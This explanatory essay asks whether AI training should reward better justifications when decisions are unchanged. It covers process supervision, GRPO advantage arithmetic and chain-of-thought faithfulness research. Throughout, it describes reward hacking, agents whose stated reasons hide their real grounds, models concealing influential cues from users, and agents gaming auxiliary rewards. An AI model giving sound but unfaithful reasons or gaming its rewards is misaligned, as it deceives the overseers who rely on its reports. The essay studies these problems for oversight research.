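# Should AI oversight reward better justifications when the decision stays the same?

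## The question, an example and the background it needs

An AI system that acts or advises on someone's behalf usually lets people check both its decision (an action, an answer or a verdict) and its justification. The justification is the reasons it states for that decision to a grader, whose score goes into training, or to a reviewer, who checks decisions once the system is in use. A developer can train the system on a score for the decision alone or score the justification as well. The case for scoring the justification is least obvious when a better one leaves the decision unchanged.

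Suppose a company gives the same data-processing job to three AI agents (language models that can run commands on a computer) and tells each to finish quickly. Clearing old log files off the disk would speed the job up, though on this machine the deletion itself is slow. All three agents keep the logs. Agent A keeps them because investigators need them and it has no permission to delete them, and it gives those reasons. Agent B keeps them because deleting them would take too long, and says so. Agent C gives the same reasons as A, but actually keeps the logs because deleting them would take too long.

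An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on the decision, so all three agents get the same score. Then the company installs a faster disk. Agent A still keeps the logs, but B and C delete them, and the investigators lose their evidence. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier scores, because the agents had not yet faced a case in which their reasons led to different actions.

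Scoring the justification helps less than one might hope, because a grader who reads only the stated reasons will rank both A and C above B. Ranking A above B seems right, but C is arguably worse than B, since B at least lets a reviewer know when to start worrying. C's reasons are sound (true, and enough to support keeping the logs) but not faithful (they did not produce the choice). So a justification reward, a training score for the quality of the stated reasons, might push a system towards A or towards C. The question is whether better justifications predict good decisions in situations that training did not cover, such as when the disk gets faster.

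Machine learning systems have long produced right outputs for the wrong reasons. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall two famous cases. Developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. A pneumonia classifier learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting signs of disease. Both systems had B's problem but, unlike B, neither stated its reasons.

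### How a language model learns from scores

A language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. It first learns to predict the next token by training on a very large body of text. Developers then shape its behavior with further training, usually using several methods in sequence. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such sequence in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a model that reasons at length before answering.

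The simplest method is imitation, also known as supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects finished examples and adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce similar text. DeepSeek used thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning for this. The model learns to copy the wording of a good reason along with the decision, but it may not pick up the disposition behind that wording, a concern that agent C illustrates.

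Preference pairs instead record which of two responses to the same request a judge marked as better. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to score any new response. For helpfulness, DeepSeek built 66,000 pairs, with an earlier DeepSeek model as the judge. That model compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the company kept only the pairs with a clear margin.

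In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question and made each attempt more or less probable depending on whether it scored above or below the group's average. The grader compared final answers with reference answers for mathematics and ran code against test cases for programming. Training with only these scores and a format check raised the accuracy of an experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The reward placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning.

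Models trained with reinforcement learning tend to exploit flaws in learned graders. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because it found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. Rewarding justifications would usually require a learned or human grader, since no simple rule can determine whether a paragraph about investigators and permissions gives a good reason.

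### Reasoning traces and justifications

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why it differs from ordinary output. First, present language models can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next, so a long enough chain of thinking has to pass through the written text, which then works as memory. Second, the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't grade the trace directly, so training shapes it only through its contribution to a well-rewarded answer. A trace can therefore contain things that a grader would punish in the answer. For example, models that exploit a flaw in a test sometimes write "Let's hack" in the trace.

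A model writes its justification for a reader, and training favours whatever readers and graders like. Agent C might note in its trace only that deletion is slow, then dwell on the investigators in its report to the company. But the trace might not reveal C's real reason. Korbak and colleagues stress that traces only partly represent the underlying computation, and that a model may do the incriminating part of its reasoning without writing it down.

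The line between the two kinds of text also depends on what the developer chooses to grade. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the helpfulness score covered only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but the harmlessness score covered the whole response, including the trace. Once a grader rewards the content of the trace, the model is in effect writing it for a reader, and the trace becomes more like a justification. Korbak and colleagues suggest that such grading might make models reason more safely, but might also make traces a poorer guide to how models reach their decisions.

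### Step feedback against answer feedback

Process supervision means giving feedback on the steps that lead to an answer, with or without feedback on the answer itself. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with a five-step solution that goes wrong at the third step. Training on the outcome may penalize all five steps, whereas process supervision can penalize the third step specifically.

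*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task, the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. The most outcome-based model learned only from whether its final answers were right, while the process-based model imitated worked solutions written by people. Their final answers were wrong at similar rates, 23.5% for the outcome-based model and 22.3% for the process-based model. But among solutions that reached the correct answer, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-based model's solutions and 11.4% of the process-based model's.

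In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day, and the task is to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model gave the correct answer, 12, but one step in its reasoning was that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

The step-error figures are noisy. When both annotators had to see a mistake for it to count, the outcome-trained model's rate was 7.9% and the other model's was 4.8%, but when one annotator was enough, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%. The gap reappeared when a reward model picked the best of 96 sampled solutions (12.4% against 4.4%), which makes chance a less likely explanation.

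Uesato and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right agreed with human labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but with its own answer-based labels only 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning against this kind of reward model reduced step errors to 5.5% without any human step labels. Their explanation is that checking the steps was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They warn against generalizing, because in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In the log-file example, by contrast, a poor reason can easily lead to the right decision.

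In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems and far more feedback, with about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They trained one reward model on final answers and another on steps. Each then chose among many solutions written by a fixed model. The step-trained reward model chose a solution with the correct final answer for 78.2% of problems and did better than the answer-trained one in every comparison. On recent science and mathematics exams, too new to be in the training data, the step-trained model scored 72.9% and the answer-trained model 63.8%.

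The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison at small scale with both models trained on the same solutions, which their large step-trained model labeled. Step feedback again gave better results. They attribute the similar results for the two methods in DeepMind's earlier comparison to the small amount of step feedback used. However, they did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, and they judged solutions only by their final answers. Their result is strong evidence that step scores help to find right answers, but it doesn't show what happens to a model's reasoning when the model is trained to score well on them.

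### Where process supervision stands in 2026

Many researchers now study models that score steps, known as process reward models. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists their uses as checking reasoning, guiding search while a model answers, self-correction and reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers applications in code, robotics and agents, but says that scores for final answers still largely dominate training. *PRO-Step* (2026) finds that the research concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct.

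Deng and colleagues write that reliable labels remain "a central bottleneck". People provided the first labels. Later methods, which *LeanPRM* (2026) reviews, sample many continuations from a step and count how often they reach the right answer; *LeanPRM* itself takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The sampling method is flawed because a model can still reach a correct answer from an incorrect step, as Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Labelling is harder still for agents, because it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers then have to estimate the action's value from the eventual outcome. In the log files example, such an estimate would again give A, B and C the same score.

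Fan and colleagues reward a checking model only for its verdict on whole solutions, without using step labels, and it still learns to find faulty steps. Their best version scored 85.2 out of 100 on a benchmark for locating the first mistake in mathematical solutions, higher than every trained step-checker they compared it with. On agent tasks, the same training raised accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to only 49.1%. Their theory predicts weaker results where success depends only loosely on whether the steps are correct.

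Some developers also resist using learned step scores in training at all. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's failed attempts, the developers also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

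*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) offers a compromise. It relies on the answer check and uses step scores only when every sampled attempt at a problem has failed. This raised average accuracy by about 20% for one small model and 12% for a larger one. When every attempt succeeds, the method doesn't use step scores, because the problem is considered already solved. Three agents that have all kept the logs would fall into that group.

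### When the answer is already right

People have mostly defended process supervision because it improves answers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) opens with a record in mathematical problem-solving, then adds the further benefit that the method trains models to reason in ways humans endorse. Lightman and colleagues use the term "negative alignment tax" for a safer method that also improves performance.

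*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) makes a theoretical case for the same defence. In its model, the information that a final result carries about an early step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in between. If each step preserves at most 85% of the information, less than 4% remains after twenty steps. Beyond some number of steps, learning from final results alone would take an impractical number of examples, so training needs feedback at intermediate steps.

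None of this is a reason to prefer A to B when the disk is slow, because there is no wrong answer to correct. A model can also get more answers right without reasoning better. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on GSM8K and got 63.7% of answers right with step rewards, against 53.8% with answer rewards. According to the abstract, the step-rewarded model's reasoning also had more valid steps. But on the 45 problems where they examined the reasoning, they rated only 22% of its traces logically well-formed, against 40% for the answer-rewarded model. The step-rewarded model was rewarded for each step that matched a reference calculation, and it wrote long chains that often contradicted themselves. The sample is small, but it suggests that step rewards may encourage matching steps without making the reasoning coherent.

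The step-error rate that Uesato and colleagues reported in 2022 is closer to the log-file question, because it counts faulty reasoning only where the answer is right. They chose it with safety in mind, since faulty reasoning behind a right answer is harder to filter out than a wrong answer. They also tried their models on pre-algebra problems from another dataset, which is roughly the test that the three agents face with the faster disk. Every model got between 60% and 70% of the answers wrong, and the kind of feedback made no noticeable difference. This is weak evidence, from one dataset and old models, but it gives no sign that the cleaner reasoning carried over into better answers on unfamiliar problems.

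## What "the same decision" means, and what outcome rewards cannot see

The three agents made the same decision on the slow disk but not on the fast disk. How much their justifications matter therefore depends on whether "the same decision" means the same in the case at hand, in every training case, or in every case that will ever arise.

### Three senses of sameness

Two judges' agreement on one case is little evidence that they will agree on others. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example with two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, working as AI judges (models that compare two responses, give reasons and pick the better one). A user had asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a length limit of 100, and both judges preferred response B to response A. The reasons o3 gave were that A broke the limit and never named the product. The reasons o3-mini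 gave were that B had emojis and a heading announcing that its advertisements were under 100 characters. Human experts had listed four considerations, and o3's reasons matched three of them while o3-mini's matched none. If o3-mini decided for the reasons it stated, a response that falsely announced it was within the limit might well have fooled it.

Agreement throughout training is a stronger condition, but systems that meet it can still decide differently on new cases, as the three agents could if every machine in training had a slow disk. Equal scores are weaker evidence than equal decisions, because two systems that are each right 80% of the time can be wrong about different cases. When Wang and colleagues trained judges in two ways, the outcome rewards stayed nearly identical, but one kind of judge then did better on benchmarks.

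A coarse grader can also give different decisions the same score. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming task about perfect squares. A model trained without any reward for its reasoning never considered negative numbers, and its program passed the basic tests but failed a more thorough set. A grader using only the basic tests would have given that program the same score as a correct one.

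If two systems would make the same decision in every case that will ever arise, the one with better justifications can't make better decisions, though its justifications could still help or mislead a reviewer. But a training record covers a limited number of cases, so nobody can know that two systems agree everywhere, except on small tasks where someone can check every possible input. Developers usually have systems that agree in training but may not agree afterwards.

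### Why outcome reward ignores the justification

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, write out the expected outcome reward of an AI judge. Suppose a right decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. To find the expected reward in one case, add up the probabilities of every output that contains the right decision:

P(right decision with justification 1) + P(right decision with justification 2) + … = P(right decision)

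The justifications don't affect the expected reward. If an agent keeps the logs 90% of the time, its expected reward is 0.9 whether it always gives A's reasons for keeping them, always gives B's, or chooses between the two by coin toss.

Outcome reward still affects reasoning. When a model writes its reasons before it decides, training reinforces the lines of reasoning that lead to the right decision more often. But it selects them only for how well they work in the training cases, and B's reasoning works as well as A's as long as the disk is slow. Emadi makes the same point about long chains of steps: a learner with outcome feedback observes what happened at each step, but can infer whether the step was valid only from its effect on outcomes. Lightman and colleagues call right answers from wrong reasoning false positives, and treat them as the main weakness of checking final answers.

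In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much undeserved credit an outcome reward can give to models that answer questions about pictures and can zoom in on part of the image. In the starting model, only 10% to 12% of the zooms were both necessary and used in reaching the answer. About two thirds of the credit from an outcome reward went to zooms that were neither necessary nor used.

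### Four correct attempts

The same indifference shows up in individual training updates. DeepSeek's method of comparing each attempt with its group's average, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives every attempt an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training makes the attempt more probable (if positive) or less probable (if negative). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give the formula:

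advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four attempts all reach the right decision, each earns 1. The mean is then 1, and every difference from it is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are therefore 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. *Save Your Saturated Data*, a 2026 paper, considers adding artificial failures to such a group. In its derivation, every correct attempt then gets the same positive advantage, which would reinforce A's, B's and C's reasons equally.

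Now suppose a grader also scores the four justifications, at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the developer adds these scores to the outcome reward. The mean justification score is 0.55, so the differences from it are +0.35, +0.15, −0.15 and −0.35. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference, which is about 0.269. Dividing by it gives advantages of about +1.30, +0.56, −0.56 and −1.30. (This is the population version of the standard deviation, which *PearlVLA* (2026) uses. Some implementations use the sample version, which would give ±1.13 and ±0.48.)

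A cautious developer might multiply the justification scores by a small weight so that they can only nudge the model. In this group the weight makes no difference:

| Attempt | Justification score | Reward at weight 1 | Reward at weight 0.01 | Advantage at either weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.009 | +1.30 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.007 | +0.56 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.004 | −0.56 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.002 | −1.30 |

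The smaller weight shrinks the differences between rewards a hundredfold, but it shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the two changes cancel. Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive this in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* for their own method, which gives extra reward to some of the solutions that reach the group's most common answer. The extra term can change a reward by at most 0.05, while the gap between agreeing and disagreeing answers is 2. In a unanimous group, the term's weight still cancels almost exactly, unless the differences are so small that the constant in the denominator, one millionth, begins to matter.

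The weight does matter in a group with both right and wrong decisions. Suppose the fourth attempt above is wrong and so gets a reward of 0.002 at a weight of 0.01. The group's standard deviation is then large, because one reward is near 0 and the others are near 1. The gap in advantage between the justifications that scored 0.9 and 0.4 falls from about 1.86 to about 0.01. The same difference in quality therefore produces a gap roughly 160 times as large when every decision is right.

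Unanimous groups also become more common as a model improves. If each attempt is right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, all four are right in about 6% of groups. This rises to 66% at a probability of 0.9 and 96% at 0.99. A justification score that hardly matters early in training can therefore later determine the advantages in nearly every group. Gwak and Ritter caution that advantages alone don't determine how much a model changes, since training also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference model. Still, giving the justification score a small weight doesn't guarantee that it will have only a weak effect on training.

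Standardizing also magnifies a grader's mistakes. If a slightly erratic grader scores four equally good justifications at 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, the first gets an advantage of about +1.41 and the last about −1.41, both larger in magnitude than any in the table. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives the same effect for recommendation systems: when the differences in a group are no bigger than the noise in the scores, chance determines which attempts training reinforces. Random errors should roughly average out over many groups, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for long justifications, would not.

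Developers can keep the weight meaningful by changing the formula, though each change has its own effects:

- They can subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. At a weight of 0.01 the largest advantage in the table is then 0.0035. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a small model trained this way learned to choose tools correctly but never learned the required output format.
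- They can divide by one number for the whole batch of tasks, which, as *ViRA* (2026) proves, preserves the ratio between any two advantages in the batch.
- They can standardize each reward separately and apply the weights afterwards, which is what Liu and colleagues recommend. The weight then survives, but small differences between justifications still grow to full size before it applies.
- They can standardize only the outcome. Peng and colleagues do this with a small fee for useless zooms, which keeps its original size.

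### Three ways to combine the scores

A developer also has to choose how to combine the two scores into a reward. One option is a weighted sum. Sun and colleagues multiply a justification score between 0 and 1 by a weight below 1 and add it to the outcome score. Before a final rescaling, a right decision gets at least 1 and a wrong one gets at most the weight, so every right decision ranks above every wrong one.

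That guarantee compares finished outputs. It doesn't stop a system from accepting a lower chance of being right in return for a better justification. Suppose an agent is unsure whether to keep a file. Keeping it is right with probability 0.6, but the reasons are hard to put into words and would score only 0.2. Deleting it is right with probability 0.4, and the agent could defend that with reasons that would score 0.9. The expected rewards are:

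| Choice | Weighted sum (weight 0.5) | Product | Decision scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the file | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Delete the file | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Under the weighted sum the agent does better by deleting the file, because that decision is easier to defend. A weight below about 0.29 would remove the incentive in this example. (Sun and colleagues use their sum to pick training examples, not as a reward for reinforcement learning, so the problem doesn't arise for them in this form.)

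Something like this trade has happened in practice. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents trained with a fixed-weight reward for good working habits on top of the outcome reward. Late in training, the score for habits rose while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before delivering a result; 44.1% of attempts were cut short, compared with 0.3% with outcome reward alone. Reducing the habit reward's weight to zero partway through training largely fixed this.

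Wang and colleagues multiply the two scores, so a wrong decision earns nothing, however well the system defends it. This fixes a problem with the weighted sum, which rewards a well-argued wrong decision more than a badly argued one. But multiplying the scores still favors deleting the file, and there is no weight to reduce. It also gives a right decision with worthless reasons the same score as a wrong decision.

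In *ReCode*, Fan and colleagues avoid that last problem by giving full credit for correct code and adding the reasoning score only if the code is correct. When they added the reasoning score unconditionally, it rose nearly to its maximum within 50 training steps while the quality of the code stagnated. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that making such bonuses conditional on correctness stopped an agent from gaming them. This remedy fails when almost no attempt succeeds, because the agent then almost never receives the bonus. It also doesn't completely remove the incentive to pick the more defensible option. In the file example, deleting still scores slightly higher, 0.76 to 0.72.

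The weighted sum, the product and the conditional bonus give different standardized advantages only when some decisions are wrong. For the four correct attempts in the earlier table, they give the same ones.

The remaining choice is to have the system make a decision and then write a separate report, with each scored on its own. The decision gets the outcome reward, which the report's score does not affect. OpenAI's "confessions", which are rewarded only for honesty, work this way. The agent with the file now has no reason to prefer the more defensible option. But the report's score also gives the system no direct incentive to decide on better grounds, so any such improvement would have to come indirectly from learning to write better reports. Peng and colleagues' method also calculates two scores separately, but it applies their total to a single output.

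### The argument for rewarding justifications

The argument for a justification reward needs four premises:

1. Outcome reward misses the difference between a good and a bad justification for the same decision.
2. Better justifications partly reflect better grounds, meaning the considerations that actually produced the decision.
3. Better grounds lead to better decisions in new cases.
4. Graders can measure the quality of justifications well enough, even while training pushes the system to score highly with them.

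The argument applies to systems whose decisions match in training but differ in other cases. If the decisions would be the same in every possible case, better grounds could not improve them.

Outcome rewards don't distinguish A from B in any one case, but perhaps they do across a large and varied set of cases. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from total rewards need not take much more data than learning from a reward at every step. The increase is at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. So a developer who wants to tell A from B could put some fast disks into the training machines instead of rewarding better justifications.

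But the theorem depends on how well the training data cover the new system's actions. Its error bound grows with the ratio of how often the new system takes an action in a given situation to how often the training data include that action there. If no training machine has a fast disk, that ratio has no upper limit and the theorem gives no guarantee. Adding varied cases is probably the better remedy when developers can foresee the variation, and the argument for justification rewards is strongest when they can't.

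The claim that better justifications partly reflect better grounds requires only that, among the justifications a model actually produces, better ones tend to come from better grounds. Agent C is the obvious counterexample, since its reasons read exactly like A's, but a tendency allows for exceptions. Sun and colleagues, who argue for scoring justifications, acknowledge that their analyses do not show that a judge's stated reasons reflect its decision process.

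Better grounds don't always lead to better decisions, because grounds that suit the training cases can fail elsewhere. An agent that sincerely refuses to delete anything without permission will do the wrong thing when a log is exposing customers' passwords and nobody is available to give permission. Reasoning that looks good can also differ from reasoning that is useful to learn from. Gwak and Ritter compared two automatic scores for choosing among correct solutions to mathematics problems. An independent AI judge rated the solutions picked by one score as slightly worse than randomly chosen correct ones. Yet training with that score improved a small model's accuracy by about as much as training with the other, whose picks the judge had preferred. The experiment didn't examine the model's grounds, but it is a reason to doubt that well-rated reasoning is always the best to train on.

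The premise that graders are good enough is the one most exposed to reward hacking, but graders can also be weak before training puts any pressure on them. Agrawal and colleagues note that models which score reasoning steps can be biased and badly calibrated. Fan and colleagues tested graders on 219 hand-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning about programming problems, where guessing would score 50%. Their own grader picked the sound reasoning 62.6% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3, the best of the general-purpose models they tried, picked it 66.9% of the time. Current models may well do better, and training with Fan and colleagues' grader still improved the code when the reasoning score counted only for correct programs.

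### The argument against

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. Graders see only text, and not the grounds of the decision.
2. With the decision fixed, better wording is the cheapest way to a higher score.
3. Better wording misleads reviewers, by making them more confident whether or not the decision is right.

If so, rewarding justifications makes systems more persuasive without improving their decisions, and reviewers catch fewer of their mistakes. Unlike the argument in favor, this objection applies even if the decisions would never differ.

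Both arguments can be partly right. Before training, better justifications might tend to come from better grounds. After thousands of updates, most of the remaining differences in score might come from wording. The important question is how much of each gain in score comes from better grounds, and neither argument alone settles it.

Graders don't have to rely on text alone. To find out whether a model used what it saw when it zoomed in, Peng and colleagues replace the enlarged part of the picture with random patches of the same image and measure how much less likely the model becomes to give the right answer. A developer could test the three agents similarly by telling them that the disk is fast and watching what they do. Such tests take extra computation, and someone has to think of the right change to make. But where they are possible, they can separate A from C, which reading the justifications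 could not do.

Liu and colleagues found that models tend to maximize the easier of two rewards first, which gives some support to the claim that wording is the easiest thing to improve. When they rewarded both correct answers and short ones, the models reached the full score for length within about 100 training steps, and correctness dipped at the same time. Moderate changes to the reward weights had little effect. But how easily better wording earns reward depends on the grader. A grader that checks each claim against the company's permission records gives little credit for polish. And an agent that already knows the investigators need the logs may find it no harder to act on that reason than to keep a separate one just for its justification.

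Better wording can also make a mistake easier for reviewers to find. A reviewer can look up a permission that the justification identifies as missing, but "deletion seemed unwise" gives them nothing to look up. Even o3-mini's weak reasons for preferring response B would have helped a reviewer who read them closely, because they reveal that the model may have accepted the length stated in the heading without checking it. Whether clearer reasons expose more errors than they hide probably depends on how much the reviewer can check.

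## Soundness, faithfulness and persuasiveness are different qualities

A grader who scores A's justification above B's may be rewarding it because its reasons are true, because they influenced the decision, or just because they sound responsible. Each of these would train the model differently, so a developer who wants better justifications has to decide what "better" means and how to measure it.

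### Four qualities

A justification is sound if its claims are true and together support the decision. A grader can check A's justification by looking up who needs the logs and who may delete them, without knowing how A works. Support comes in degrees. B's claim that deletion is slow is true and is a fair reason to keep the logs if only speed matters, but a grader who knows about the investigators would say it leaves out most of what makes the decision right.

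A justification is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision. Readers can't tell this from the text alone, because the same words are faithful when A writes them but not when C does.

Persuasiveness is how much a justification raises a reader's confidence in the decision, whether or not the decision is right. If a reviewer thinks a decision is 60% likely to be right before reading the justification and 85% likely afterwards, the justification's persuasiveness for that reviewer is 25 percentage points. B's frank explanation might well have a negative score because it lowers the reader's confidence, even though B made the right decision.

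Predictiveness is how much a justification helps a reader predict what the system will do in a changed case. It is the quality closest to what the company needs when it installs a faster disk. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) separates two prediction tasks that researchers have used. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the task that defines predictiveness here, the reader sees the original input, output and explanation and predicts what the model will do when the input changes. We would learn little about the three agents from forward simulation, because their justifications reveal the decision.

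### Good reasons and the reasons people act on

Philosophers make a similar distinction between normative reasons, which count in favor of an action, and motivating reasons, which are the ones someone actually acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she then defended the tax by citing obesity, she would be in C's position. Her justification would be sound because it gives a normative reason, but unfaithful because that reason didn't motivate her.

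The same gap exists for beliefs, which matters for systems whose decision is an answer or a verdict. Someone can have good evidence for a belief but hold it for another reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, a belief is based on a reason if and only if that is the reason for which the person holds it. Under most theories, the reason must cause the belief, but causing it isn't enough. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled and spills hot tea on his leg. Seeing Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for believing it.

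*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes several alternatives to the causal theory. In one, what matters is whether the reason seems good to the person, and in another, what the person would say in defense of the belief. Neither is much use for oversight, because C could pass both tests by sincerely approving of A's reasons and reciting them. In a dispositional theory, what matters is whether the person would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. This is the easiest to test experimentally, since a tester can take the reason away and see whether the belief changes.

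### Hard cases

C's justification is sound but unfaithful, so it misleads anyone who uses it to predict what C will do on a fast disk. B's justification is faithful and highly predictive, although B's grounds for the decision are poor. A faithful or predictive justification exposes bad grounds but doesn't make the decision well grounded, and exposing them helps only if someone reads the justification and acts on it.

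Sometimes a decision has two causes, either of which would have been enough. The encyclopedia's entry on basing compares this to a table with four legs at the corners and one in the center, which would stay up on either the corner legs or the center leg alone. It says that a belief with two such causes is based on both.

Suppose an agent D would keep the logs for the investigators' sake alone, and would also keep them just because deletion is slow. D mentions only the investigators, so its justification is faithful about that reason but incomplete. A reader relying on it would correctly predict that D will keep the logs on a fast disk, but would wrongly expect D to delete them from a slow disk once the investigators had finished and given permission. D is also awkward to test, because neither speeding up the disk nor getting permission changes its decision on its own. A tester who changes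 one thing at a time would conclude that neither consideration mattered.

An agent may also find a good reason only after deciding. Suppose that E keeps the logs because deletion is slow, then remembers the investigators while writing its report. If E had thought of them earlier, that reason alone would have led it to keep the logs. Philosophers disagree about a related case, Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer. The lawyer believes that a client is innocent of a murder because fortune-telling cards say so, then discovers a complicated but correct argument for the same conclusion. Only faith in the cards is strong enough to sustain the belief. Lehrer thinks the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge, but Alvin Goldman thinks it can't if the cards alone determine the belief. In Marshall Swain's theory, a belief is based on a reason if, roughly, the reason would have produced the belief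 in the absence of the actual cause.

E's justification is unfaithful by the definition used here, because the investigators' needs didn't produce the decision. But unlike C's stated reason, E's can change what E does, and that difference matters more than the label "unfaithful". On a fast disk, E keeps the logs if it thinks of the investigators before it acts.

| Agent | What produced the decision | Stated reason | Sound? | Faithful? | Does it predict behavior on a fast disk? |
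|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investigators' needs | Investigators' needs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Slow deletion | Slow deletion | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
| C | Slow deletion | Investigators' needs | Yes | No | No |
| D | Both, each sufficient | Investigators' needs | Yes | Yes, but incomplete | Yes |
| E | Slow deletion | Investigators' needs, remembered later | Yes | No | If E remembers them in time |

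A grader who reads only the reports can't tell A, C, D and E apart, so researchers have developed tests that change something and observe what the model does.

### Planting a cue

The most common faithfulness test adds a consideration whose effect the tester can measure, then checks whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They biased the worked examples in a prompt, for instance by always putting the correct answer in the same position. The bias shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

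Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the method to two reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), using six kinds of cue. According to Young, when a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones. Training with outcome rewards improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains leveled off. When this training taught models to exploit the cues for reward, their traces acknowledged it less than 2% of the time.

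Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues pointing to a wrong answer. In one cue, a Stanford professor favored that answer, and in another, it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. Young counted a cue as influential if the model switched from its original answer to the suggested one. With the five cues that added text to the question, models switched this way in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each trace openly relied on the cue.

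The trace acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. Model size explained little of the difference. The kind of cue mattered more. The rate was 79.4% when the cue was an unauthorized answer key, but only 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given the answer in an earlier conversation.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers score the traces. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three AI judges, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor cue, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude was the judge. The second method may have scored higher because it counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's view. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% by Claude's judgment, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found,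 and Young thinks more explicit cues are part of the reason. A single percentage from a cue test is therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general.

Young's comparison of traces with final answers matters most for justifications. A rough keyword count found acknowledgments of the cue in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of the answers written for the user. For OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so a reviewer who saw only that model's answers would have had no sign that the cue had mattered.

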